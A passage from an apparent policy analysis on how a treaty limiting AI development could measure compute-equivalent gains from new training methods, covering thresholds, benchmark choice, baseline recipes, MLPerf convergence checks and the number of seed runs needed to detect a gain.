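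Unless the laboratory has adopted strong protective measures, Davidson would also have it pause earlier, when it makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. For the same laboratory, this means a gain of 8. He uses three years' worth of progress so that a short lucky streak doesn't trigger a pause. But at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, three years of progress is a gain of about 20, so an industry moving at that pace would have used up the entire margin in the earlier example by the time the warning came.

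A measure of pace includes small improvements that a threshold for individual results would miss. But researchers can't use it to determine whether a particular project is legal, and it detects a problem only after the methods exist. It would be more useful for deciding when to lower the compute cap or the research threshold.

### A low threshold or a high one

A threshold of 1.1 would restrict a lot of ordinary engineering, including the small multipliers that Amodei says companies find frequently. The MIRI agreement permits work on specialized applications, but engineers trying to make a permitted model cheaper to train could easily find a gain of 1.2 that also works for general-purpose models. Regulators would have to examine many changes that pose little risk, and a gain this small may be hard to detect at all. But with this threshold, no single legal discovery could use up more than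 3% of a twentyfold margin.

A threshold of 10 would be much easier to administer, because few results would come near it. But it would permit the Chinchilla correction and, by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the transformer. Two independent methods with gains of 5 each would also be legal, though their combined gain of 25 would exceed the twentyfold margin. An agreement meant to stop progress toward superintelligence could hardly allow gains that large.

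The evidence on pretraining supports a threshold of about 2. That would exempt most of the component changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, but restrict the two to which they attribute 88% of the progress. It is also close to a quarter of a twentyfold margin on a log scale, which is a factor of about 2.1. This argument is only as reliable as the reconstruction behind it, which extrapolates from small models and leaves out most improvements to data. If recent progress has come mainly from better data, in steps of about 1.2 each, a threshold of 2 would miss most of it, since six such steps in a year compound to a factor of about 3.

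Drafters could reduce this risk by using two thresholds. The MIRI agreement and the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* already distinguish controlled research from banned research but don't say how to tell them apart. Governments could monitor work with a gain above 1.5 and ban work with a gain above 2. Monitoring would show how quickly moderate gains were arriving, so governments could lower the cap before the margin ran out.

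Writing the rule as a share of the remaining margin instead of a fixed number would also help. On a log scale, a quarter of a twentyfold margin gives a threshold of 2.1. If legal improvements had reduced the margin to 5, the same rule would give 1.5.

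## Which benchmarks should measure the gain?

A threshold of 2 is ambiguous unless the law specifies how to measure capability, because one technique can have very different gains on different benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text had a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks but more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks. The law could use loss, a single benchmark or an index that combines many benchmarks, and the choice would often determine whether a technique is legal.

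### The gain from reasoning training

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, is probably the most important recent example. Epoch AI estimated the gain by comparing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute across OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute.

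The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for several OpenAI reasoning models on GPQA, on the hardest problems in MATH (a collection of high-school competition problems), and on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and found gains on the order of 10. The gains from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. For the version of Claude 3.7 with the largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA.

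Reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores from matching pairs of models. They were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspects that the gains are largest in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to train on such problems. Most benchmarks consist of problems like these, so they may overstate how much reasoning training helps with other work.

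These estimates are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it ignored other improvements made in the meantime. The reasoning models also used far more inference compute. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per question, and Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to the extra text, apparently on a logarithmic scale. If so, the measured gain would be about threefold instead of tenfold under a law that allowed both models the same inference compute.

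### Loss

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, even for very small models, so a cheap experiment can detect a modest improvement. But loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and training a model to reason or to use a calculator or a web browser has a different aim. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training may have been a larger advance than the transformer, at least on the benchmarks it examined, yet a law based on loss alone would probably have exempted reasoning training.

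One compromise is to measure loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The tester gives the model a question and records how much probability the model assigns to the reference answer, usually in bits per byte of text. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with ordinary scoring, using models trained on 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, it checked whether the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at a billion, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

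They also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark. The signal is the difference between the best and worst scores among models with similar compute. The noise is how much one model's score fluctuates between checkpoints, the copies saved near the end of training. (They divided both by the average score, so that different units are comparable.)

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, ordinary score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct rankings, ordinary score | Correct rankings, bits per byte |
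|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

Small experiments on the two mathematics benchmarks were no better than chance with ordinary scoring, but they became useful when scored in bits per byte. This change doesn't always help. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters, switching to bits per byte reduced the error on 73% of benchmarks but raised it from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test.

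Measuring bits per byte on reference solutions would still miss much of the benefit of reasoning training, because a model can get better at reaching the right answer in its own way without assigning more probability to the reference solution. Bits per byte is a good way to test changes to pretraining, but techniques that change how a model solves problems need a test that scores the model's answers.

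### Single benchmarks

A benchmark score usually stays at chance level until models are large enough to solve some of the problems, then rises, and then flattens near the top. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models from before November 2023 scored at chance until their training compute reached about 10²² FLOP. Below that point, an experiment might show no gain even from an excellent technique.

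The scores also depend on how closely the training resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, at equal compute, models trained after November 2023 outscored older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both differences shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The apparent progress in what models could achieve with a given amount of compute fell to about a sixth of its original size.

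Their other experiments support the explanation that the newer models led mostly because they had more practice. Fine-tuning only the older models gave them a similar advantage over their original versions, and fine-tuning both groups removed it. On ARC Challenge, another science test, new and old models did equally well when the tester compared the probabilities they gave to each possible answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models led by 12 points because they were better at multiple-choice tests, not because they had more knowledge of science.

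A law could therefore wrongly treat exam practice as a more efficient way to train. Giving the baseline and the modified model the same practice before the test would largely prevent this. It would also make smaller experiments useful, because 64,000 practice questions lowered the compute at which MMLU scores rose above chance from about 10²² to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But the practice could hide a real gain from better training data if the new data teach the same skills as the practice questions. The study predates most reasoning models, so it doesn't show that their gains would disappear in the same way.

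### Combined indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, related by

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to all the scores together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the slopes of two benchmarks with the same difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more capability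 points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks.

The index combines easy and hard tests, so it can track progress over a much wider range than any one of them. It also seems to measure something beyond the tests themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared it with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, while the median individual benchmark explained 62%.

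But the index assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. Claude models scored higher than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower on a test of locating photographs, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. In an example from Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model has 160 points in mathematics but 155 overall. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scores each model on four separate abilities.

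The index would be awkward to use in court. Epoch AI refits it as new results arrive, so a model's score can change without a new test. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are especially uncertain because few models do well on them, and Ho, Denain and colleagues think their own estimates are probably too high. The size of a point also depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection by comparing the index to IQ. A regulator could avoid the last problem by fitting the index against the baseline's training compute and expressing the gain as a ratio of compute, but the index would still dilute a large gain in one field.

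For these reasons, the index seems more useful for deciding when to lower a compute cap than for judging a single technique. To judge a technique, a regulator could calculate its gain on each test and then combine the gains.

### Mean, maximum or weighted basket

Suppose a technique has a gain of 1.2 on loss and 9 on mathematics. Whether it exceeds a threshold of 2 depends on how the law combines the two figures.

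| Rule | Combined gain | Restricted at a threshold of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 1.2 | No |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.1 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 3.3 | Yes |
| Maximum | 9 | Yes |
| Basket, 80% loss and 20% mathematics | 1.8 | No |
| Basket, 70% loss and 30% mathematics | 2.2 | Yes |

The arithmetic mean is a poor choice because gains are ratios. If a technique multiplied efficiency by 9 on one test and divided it by 9 on another, the arithmetic mean would be 4.6, although the technique had only traded one ability for another. The geometric mean would be 1. The baskets in the table are weighted geometric means, so the 80/20 basket gives 1.2^0.8 × 9^0.2, or about 1.8.

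Taking the maximum gain across all benchmarks would ensure that a large gain in a dangerous field always counts. It would also restrict a technique that improves only translation or chess, if the law included tests of those skills. Adding a test could make the law stricter but not more lenient. More tests would also make it more likely that at least one measured gain exceeds the threshold by chance.

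A basket avoids these problems, but the result depends heavily on the weights. In this example, the technique becomes restricted once mathematics counts for slightly more than 25%. A large basket can also hide a large gain on a single test. With 20 equally weighted tests, a ninefold gain on one test and none on the others gives a combined gain of only 1.12. A combined gain of 2 would require a gain of about a millionfold on that one test.

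The best rule is probably a basket of benchmarks for general improvements, plus separate limits for a few fields that governments consider dangerous. These separate limits should be higher than 2, since gains on benchmarks tend to be larger than gains on loss. If the limit for mathematics were 5, the technique in the example would be restricted even under the 80/20 basket. A technique that improved only chess would remain legal, consistent with the MIRI agreement's exemption for specialized applications.

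### Saturated and faulty tests

According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that some last only months. A saturated benchmark no longer shows which of two good models is better. For example, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly every question right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, although o3 is clearly more capable on the combined index.

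Near the top of the scale, small differences in score imply large differences in capability. Under the ECI formula, going from 97% to 98% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. On a test with 50 problems, each problem is worth 2 percentage points, so one lucky answer could greatly change the estimated gain.

However, a test that is useless for frontier models may still work for a law, which needs a test on which the *baseline* scores near the middle of the range at the reference compute. If the reference compute is far below what frontier developers use, an older benchmark may be better than a new one. Epoch AI applies a similar criterion to its index, including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

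Faulty questions make scores near the top even less reliable. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether a model has fixed each of 500 real problems in Python software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned.

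That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model could hardly score above 84% without having memorized answers. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

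OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

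Even a sound automated test may not measure useful work. The evaluation organization METR asked four maintainers of software used in SWE-bench Verified to review solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these solutions (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

A model's score also depends on how the tester runs the benchmark. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a comparison in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded the software that lets models work on the tasks. A law would have to specify the prompts, tools and limits on computation along with the questions, and require the same ones for both models.

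### Secret questions and a changing basket

Keeping the questions secret would make it harder to train on the answers. OpenAI now favors benchmarks that experts write privately, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests including private tests in any index that regulators use. Secrecy doesn't prevent practice on similar questions, though, so both models would still need the same preparation. Laboratories could also learn about a secret test by submitting many slightly different models and comparing the scores. A regulator could reduce this by limiting submissions and reporting only whether the gain exceeded the threshold.

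Secret questions also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified could read the instructions, the tests and the reference solutions. A government agency using secret questions would need to pay for similar reviews, and a researcher who disputed a result would need some way to challenge a question without seeing the rest. If the agency published questions when it retired them, outsiders could check them for mistakes, and researchers could estimate a gain before submitting anything.

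The basket of benchmarks has to change over time as questions are retired. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed limiting how much the average score on a basket of leading benchmarks could rise each year. Another compared this to how economists measure inflation and suggested using the basket to adjust the limit on training compute. The first commenter later noticed that the rule would encourage developers to move into fields the basket didn't cover. Average scores are also a poor measure of progress, because a point near the top of a test represents much more progress than a point in the middle. It would be better to average compute-equivalent gains.

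When statisticians replace a product in a price index, they can compare the prices of the old and new products over the same period, so that the replacement itself doesn't look like inflation. A regulator could similarly measure a set of known techniques on both the old test and its replacement. Suppose these techniques have a typical gain of 2 on the old test and 4 on the new one. Without an adjustment, replacing the test would make the law much stricter. Taking the square root of gains on the new test would keep the two tests consistent for a typical technique, because a gain of 4 would count as 2.

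No adjustment will work equally well for every technique, so some techniques would still change status when the basket changed. In the earlier example, raising the weight of mathematics from 20% to 30% made a legal technique illegal. Regulators should therefore judge a project by the basket in force when it began, and announce changes well in advance.

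## Which training recipe should serve as the baseline?

A compute-equivalent gain is a ratio, so it depends on the baseline recipe as much as on the new technique. Gundlach and colleagues give mixture of experts a gain of 2 over a dense transformer, which uses its whole network for every token. The gain would be 1 over a recipe that already includes mixture of experts. They estimate that a modern mixture-of-experts transformer has a gain of 3,360 over an LSTM, mostly from changes other than mixture of experts. If a law used an LSTM as its baseline and set the threshold at 2, a researcher could make today's transformers a thousand times less efficient and still exceed the threshold.

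The baseline also affects how fast the field seems to improve. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods but are trained with more compute each year. The models' gain over dense transformers stays at 2, so the measured rate of progress is zero. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though the methods stay the same, because transformers benefit more from extra compute than LSTMs do. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that rapid progress relative to a fixed algorithm doesn't guarantee any progress relative to current models.

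All of that growth comes from compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the training compute of notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, so growth of 63% a year means the gain rises by a factor of about 2.2 with every tenfold increase in compute. A law with a fixed reference compute avoids this problem, because the gain over an LSTM at, say, 10²⁴ FLOP changes only when the method changes. But that gain is still so large that the threshold would be useless, so the baseline has to be close to current practice.

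### What a baseline has to specify

Naming a model or an optimizer is not enough, because two teams can train the same model with different data and settings and get very different results. An official baseline would have to specify at least the following:

| Part of the recipe | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Every type of layer, and how width and depth grow with compute |
| Data | The exact files, how training samples from them, and any models that wrote or filtered the text |
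| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text |
| Optimizer | The update rule and the numerical precision |
| Tuned settings | The values at each model size, and which ones a tester may change |
| Code | The source code and the version of every supporting program |
| Hardware | The machines on which the agency has reproduced the result |

The recipe has to work at many model sizes, since calculating a gain may require baseline runs with different amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues kept their transformers' ratio of depth to width constant and fitted a curve relating the best learning rate to model size. A regulator could publish similar rules, so that testers don't have to choose new settings for each run.

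The choice of data may matter most if, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests, better data explain most of the recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while a newer one, DCLM, had a tenfold gain claimed by its creators. If the baseline used an old dataset, any project that trained on DCLM might exceed a threshold of 2 even if its researchers changed nothing else. Requiring everyone to train on the official data would solve this, but the law would not cover any improvements to data. A better rule would let the data differ and test the baseline model and the project's model on the same held-out text.

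Data and tokenizers also affect how a drop in loss converts into a gain. Another team used the same tokenizer as Gundlach and colleagues, with slightly different data, and got a similar scaling exponent (g in the earlier formula), between 0.092 and 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and different data and got a much higher exponent. Differences in data and tokenizers may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the fits compared earlier.

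### How MLPerf checks for faster learning

Engineers already maintain detailed baselines for MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the consortium MLCommons that hardware companies use to compare their systems. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that each test measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. In the closed division, entrants must use the same model as an official reference implementation, so that the results compare hardware and software. The open division allows other models.

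MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for reference writers, covers most of the items in the table above. It requires them to list the settings that entrants may tune and the permitted values, freeze the versions of all supporting software, and use 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. The code must run on one of four listed machines, each with eight Nvidia or AMD chips. The data must stay available until a year after the benchmark's last use. An agreement that might last decades would need to keep its data much longer.

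MLPerf flags entries that learn faster than the reference. It requires at least twice as many training runs for the reference as for an entry, and a record of how much training each reference run needs to reach the target. MLCommons calls these results reference convergence points. According to Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction*, a program compares each closed entry with them, and an entry is invalid if it needs less training than a lower bound derived from the reference. If an entry uses the same settings as the reference but needs fewer passes through the data, MLCommons normalizes its result to the expected number of passes.

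*Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, by the GitHub user psyhtest, reports an entry that failed this check. In 20 reference runs, Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, needed an average of 215,040 training samples to reach the target. The checker allowed a speedup of about 4%, so an entry had to average at least 206,333 samples, but this one averaged 180,576. Both used the same model, so compute is roughly proportional to samples, and the entry had a compute-equivalent gain of 215,040/180,576, or about 1.19.

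This gain may have come entirely from tuning. MLCommons lets entrants in this benchmark adjust the learning rate, the batch size (how many samples the model processes before each update) and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises. psyhtest proposed either slowing the entry down by changing the warm-up and the learning rate, or having Nvidia submit new reference runs. Under a law with a threshold of 1.1, the entrant could have been accused of restricted research for choosing better settings than the reference used.

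MLCommons holds the training method constant to compare hardware. A regulator could adapt this system to compare training methods by holding the hardware constant instead. It would have to count operations rather than training samples, because a new architecture may use a different amount of compute for each sample.

MLCommons also replaces outdated references. Its pretraining benchmark used GPT-3, a model from 2020. In July 2024, the consortium considered a proposal to switch to Llama 3.1 405B. MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* notes that newer models were larger and used better components, such as a different way of encoding word order. A task force agreed that Llama 3.1 405B best represented current pretraining, and MLCommons adopted it.

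### Frozen, updated or best lawful recipe

An agreement could freeze the baseline when governments sign, update it on a schedule, or compare each project with the best lawful recipe at the time. Suppose the threshold is a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency and the agency updates the baseline every January to include the lawful methods of the previous year. If researchers improve efficiency by a factor of 1.4 each year, they never cross the threshold, but after five years their recipe is about 5.4 times (1.4⁵) as efficient as the original.

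| Year | Gain over the updated baseline | Gain over the frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

With a frozen baseline, the second improvement would exceed the threshold, but only if the law requires testers to combine each new technique with the earlier ones. If testers added each technique to the frozen recipe separately, each could still have a gain of 1.4 and remain legal.

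But testing the whole recipe against a frozen baseline credits researchers with gains that were already known. Anyone who builds on the lawful method from the first year starts with a gain of 1.4, so a further improvement of only 8% takes the total above 1.5. If a method with a gain of 2 then leaks from a secret project, any project that uses it exceeds the threshold, even if the project's own contribution makes training slightly less efficient. A frozen baseline therefore limits the field's total progress but is a poor measure of the size of a particular discovery.

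The date of the freeze matters too. Scher and colleagues expect methods and data to improve between the drafting of their agreement and its entry into force, so models trained at the cap will be more capable than today's, perhaps much more. If efficiency triples each year and negotiations take two years, methods will be 9 times as efficient as a baseline written into the first draft by the time the agreement begins. Governments should use the draft to specify how the baseline will be chosen, then choose and train it shortly before the agreement takes effect.

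Freezing the baseline lets the agency keep using the same tests for longer, because the baseline's benchmark scores at the reference compute never rise.

Comparing each project with the best lawful recipe would measure its contribution more accurately, but would not limit total progress. If researchers made three 1.4-fold improvements each year, each would be legal, yet the combined gain after five years would be 1.4¹⁵, or about 156-fold. Researchers would also struggle to identify the best lawful recipe, because it could change while they were working and nobody might yet have combined all the lawful methods.

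Updating the baseline once a year prevents this rapid compounding if the law tests complete recipes. Two improvements by a factor of 1.4 in the same year would give a gain of 1.96 over January's baseline, so the second would be illegal. Total progress could not exceed a factor of 1.5 a year, or about 7.6 in five years. Updating twice a year would raise the limit to 2.25 a year, or about 58 in five years, so drafters have to choose the schedule and the threshold together.

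At the unrestricted pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, the field would use up a yearly allowance of 1.5 in about four months. Further improvements would then be illegal until the next update, so legality would depend partly on the date. Suppose a researcher adds an improvement of 1.1 to a lawful method with a gain of 1.4. In December, the combined gain is 1.54, which is illegal. In January, after the agency has added the earlier method to the baseline, the same work has a gain of only 1.1 and is legal. Some researchers would wait for the update, which would at least slow them down.

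A yearly baseline seems best for judging individual projects. The agency should also keep the original baseline, because Gundlach and colleagues are right that a trend in efficiency means little without a fixed reference.

### Public and private recipes

Researchers can test their work against an official baseline only if its recipe is public, but companies keep their best recipes secret. Suppose a leading company's recipe is three times as efficient as the public baseline, and a university group finds a method that improves on the public baseline by a factor of 1.6. The company may have been using the method for years, in which case it would show no gain over the company's recipe. Publishing it would still give it to everyone else, including anyone with hidden chips, so gains should be measured against the public baseline.

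The opposite can happen when a company has neglected a well-known method. If the public baseline already includes the method, its official gain is 1, but adding it to the company's otherwise superior recipe might make that recipe 1.6 times as efficient. The most efficient recipe in the world would then be 4.8 times as efficient as the public baseline instead of 3 times. A law that covered only methods unknown to the public would not cover this improvement.

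Testing the company's complete recipe against the public baseline wouldn't work either. The recipe had a gain of 3 before the company did any new research, so even a project that changed nothing would exceed a threshold of 1.5. The law could avoid this by measuring work that stays inside a company against the company's own recipe, and work the company publishes or shares against the public baseline.

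This would require companies to show their recipes to inspectors when the agreement begins. A company would have an incentive to exaggerate its recipe's efficiency, because a more efficient starting point makes later gains look smaller. Inspectors would therefore have to run the recipe themselves, or watch the company do so, and record the result. They would also need to update this baseline on the same schedule as the public one. Otherwise, a company could make many small improvements and have each one measured against the last.

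### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Competitors can close a gap in capability quickly. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated how fast the compute needed to match existing models fell between 2023 and 2025. It grouped models by score on an index of about ten benchmarks. For each capability level, it found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the decline in compute.

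A weighted average across the levels gave a gain of about 60 a year, while the median was 16. These are estimates of catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a capability with less compute once somebody has achieved it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise the highest capability that developers can reach, assuming some rate of compute growth. Catching up can be easier because developers can train on a stronger model's answers and already know that the goal is achievable.

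The results ranged from about 2× a year to about 30,000×, depending on the level. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the high estimate came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The critic withdrew that claim after the author removed both models and the average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The critic still thought the method overestimated catch-up progress, partly because newer models may have been trained more for the benchmarks, but agreed that the older estimate of 3× a year was too low.

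The analysis also left out proprietary models without good compute estimates. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's performance tier, and may have used less compute than Grok 3. If so, the later decline in compute needed at that tier would look less steep. Under a law that used the first public result as its baseline, a newcomer could likewise get credit for progress that a company had already made in secret.

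Catch-up is a serious problem for a compute cap, but a high catch-up rate doesn't mean that researchers are making many new discoveries. A laboratory that replaces an old recipe with published methods might cut its compute needs tenfold without discovering anything. If the baseline includes those methods, the laboratory's gain is 1, meaning no improvement over the baseline. Research rules should treat such copying as use of an existing method and let the compute cap limit what the laboratory trains.

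The baseline also has to specify which existing models people may use to write training data. If it includes text from the best openly released model, a project that uses the same text shows no gain from it. If the baseline permits only human-written text, every project that trains on another model's output starts with a large measured gain, even though the technique is well known. The agency would have to reconsider which models to permit whenever somebody released a stronger one.

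### A list of approved methods

An agency could also build the baseline from a list of approved training methods. Under the MIRI agreement, the authorities would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so they could record the methods developers used. Researchers could then check a method against the list without running an experiment.

A list of approved methods would not be enough to define the baseline, because two laboratories could use the same architecture, optimizer and data filters and still get different results if they combined or tuned them differently. To measure a gain, the agency would have to choose one combination, train a model with it at the reference compute and publish the result. It would also have to decide whether a better combination of approved methods counted as new research.

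The approval system would also miss methods used only in small models, because runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A technique could be popular in those models for years without appearing on the list, and the first developer to use it in a larger run would seem to have discovered it. Companies might ask the agency to keep their methods confidential, and researchers can't compare their work with a baseline that includes secret methods.

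If an official approved an efficient new optimizer for a medical model and the agency automatically added it to the baseline, other researchers could use it without counting its capability gain. The agency should therefore decide separately whether a developer may use a method in a particular run and whether that method should become part of the baseline for everyone.

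## When can a measured gain be told apart from chance and better tuning?

If an agency trains the official baseline twice with the same code, data and hardware, it will usually get two slightly different losses. Before training starts, a program fills the model with random numbers and shuffles the text, and both depend on a starting value called the seed. Seed variance, usually reported as a standard deviation, is the spread in results between runs that differ only in their seeds. If this spread is large compared with the effect of a new technique, a single comparison can easily put the technique on the wrong side of a threshold.

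Tuning is a separate source of error from chance. Every training method has settings that researchers adjust by trial and error, such as the learning rate, and a carefully tuned method will often beat a poorly tuned one for that reason alone. Repeating an experiment averages out chance but doesn't correct bad tuning, because every repetition uses the same settings.

### How much do identical runs differ?

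van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The seed determined both the initial parameters and the text in each batch. Most runs of the same size developed in much the same way and ended with similar accuracy. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters went wrong. Their loss suddenly spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size.

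If an agency trained only one baseline and got a run like these, almost any competent method would seem to have a large gain. Training several baselines would make the failure obvious, but the agency would still need a rule for handling it. That rule has to be fixed in advance and applied to both methods, because discarding only the new method's bad runs would exaggerate its gain. Stopping bad runs early may not save much compute. Van der Wal and colleagues could predict a run's final accuracy from statistics about its parameters, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

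Average scores also hide a lot of variation. Models that differed only in their random seeds agreed only moderately on individual test questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same 1.2-billion-parameter baseline trained on two brands of chip. The average score across 12 benchmarks differed by only 0.01 percentage points, but scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to 2.5 points. Separate limits for fields such as mathematics would therefore need more repeated runs than a limit on the average across a broad set of benchmarks.

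In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) measured how much loss varies between training runs of the same model. They trained a transformer with 223 million parameters five times, stopping each run after an eighth of the full training, and the standard deviation of the loss was 0.005 nats. The model learned to fill in missing passages, so the figure may be somewhat different for models that predict the next word. Five runs also give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.014 nats if the losses follow a normal distribution.

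Some of the modified transformers varied much more than the baseline. The standard deviation was 0.036 for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and about 0.3 for two others that shared parameters between layers and compressed the vocabulary table. An agency can't assume that a new method varies as little as the baseline.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose the threshold is 1.05 and the agency wants to catch a method with a true gain of 1.10. At a loss of 3.0, using the conversion from loss with the original Chinchilla constants, a gain of 1.05 lowers the loss by 0.0098 nats and a gain of 1.10 lowers it by 0.0190. The agency has to detect a difference of a little over 0.009 nats. The number of runs it needs is

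n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

where n is the number of runs for each method, so the total is 2n. The standard deviation of the loss between seeds is s, and d is the difference in loss to detect. The value of z_a depends on how often the agency is willing to restrict a method whose gain is only 1.05. For a 5% risk in a one-sided test, it is 1.645. The value of z_b depends on how often the agency is willing to miss the method with a gain of 1.10. For a 20% risk, which statisticians call 80% power, it is 0.842. The formula starts with a 2 because the baseline's average and the new method's average are both uncertain.

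If the standard deviation is 0.005 nats, n is 3.6, so the agency needs 4 runs per method. If it is 0.01 nats, the agency needs 15. The formula treats the standard deviation as known. An agency that had to estimate it from the same few runs would need about 5 runs instead of 4 in the first case.

| Threshold | True gain | Baseline loss | Runs per method if s = 0.005 | Runs per method if s = 0.01 |
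|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 4 | 15 |
| 1.05 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 24 | 96 |
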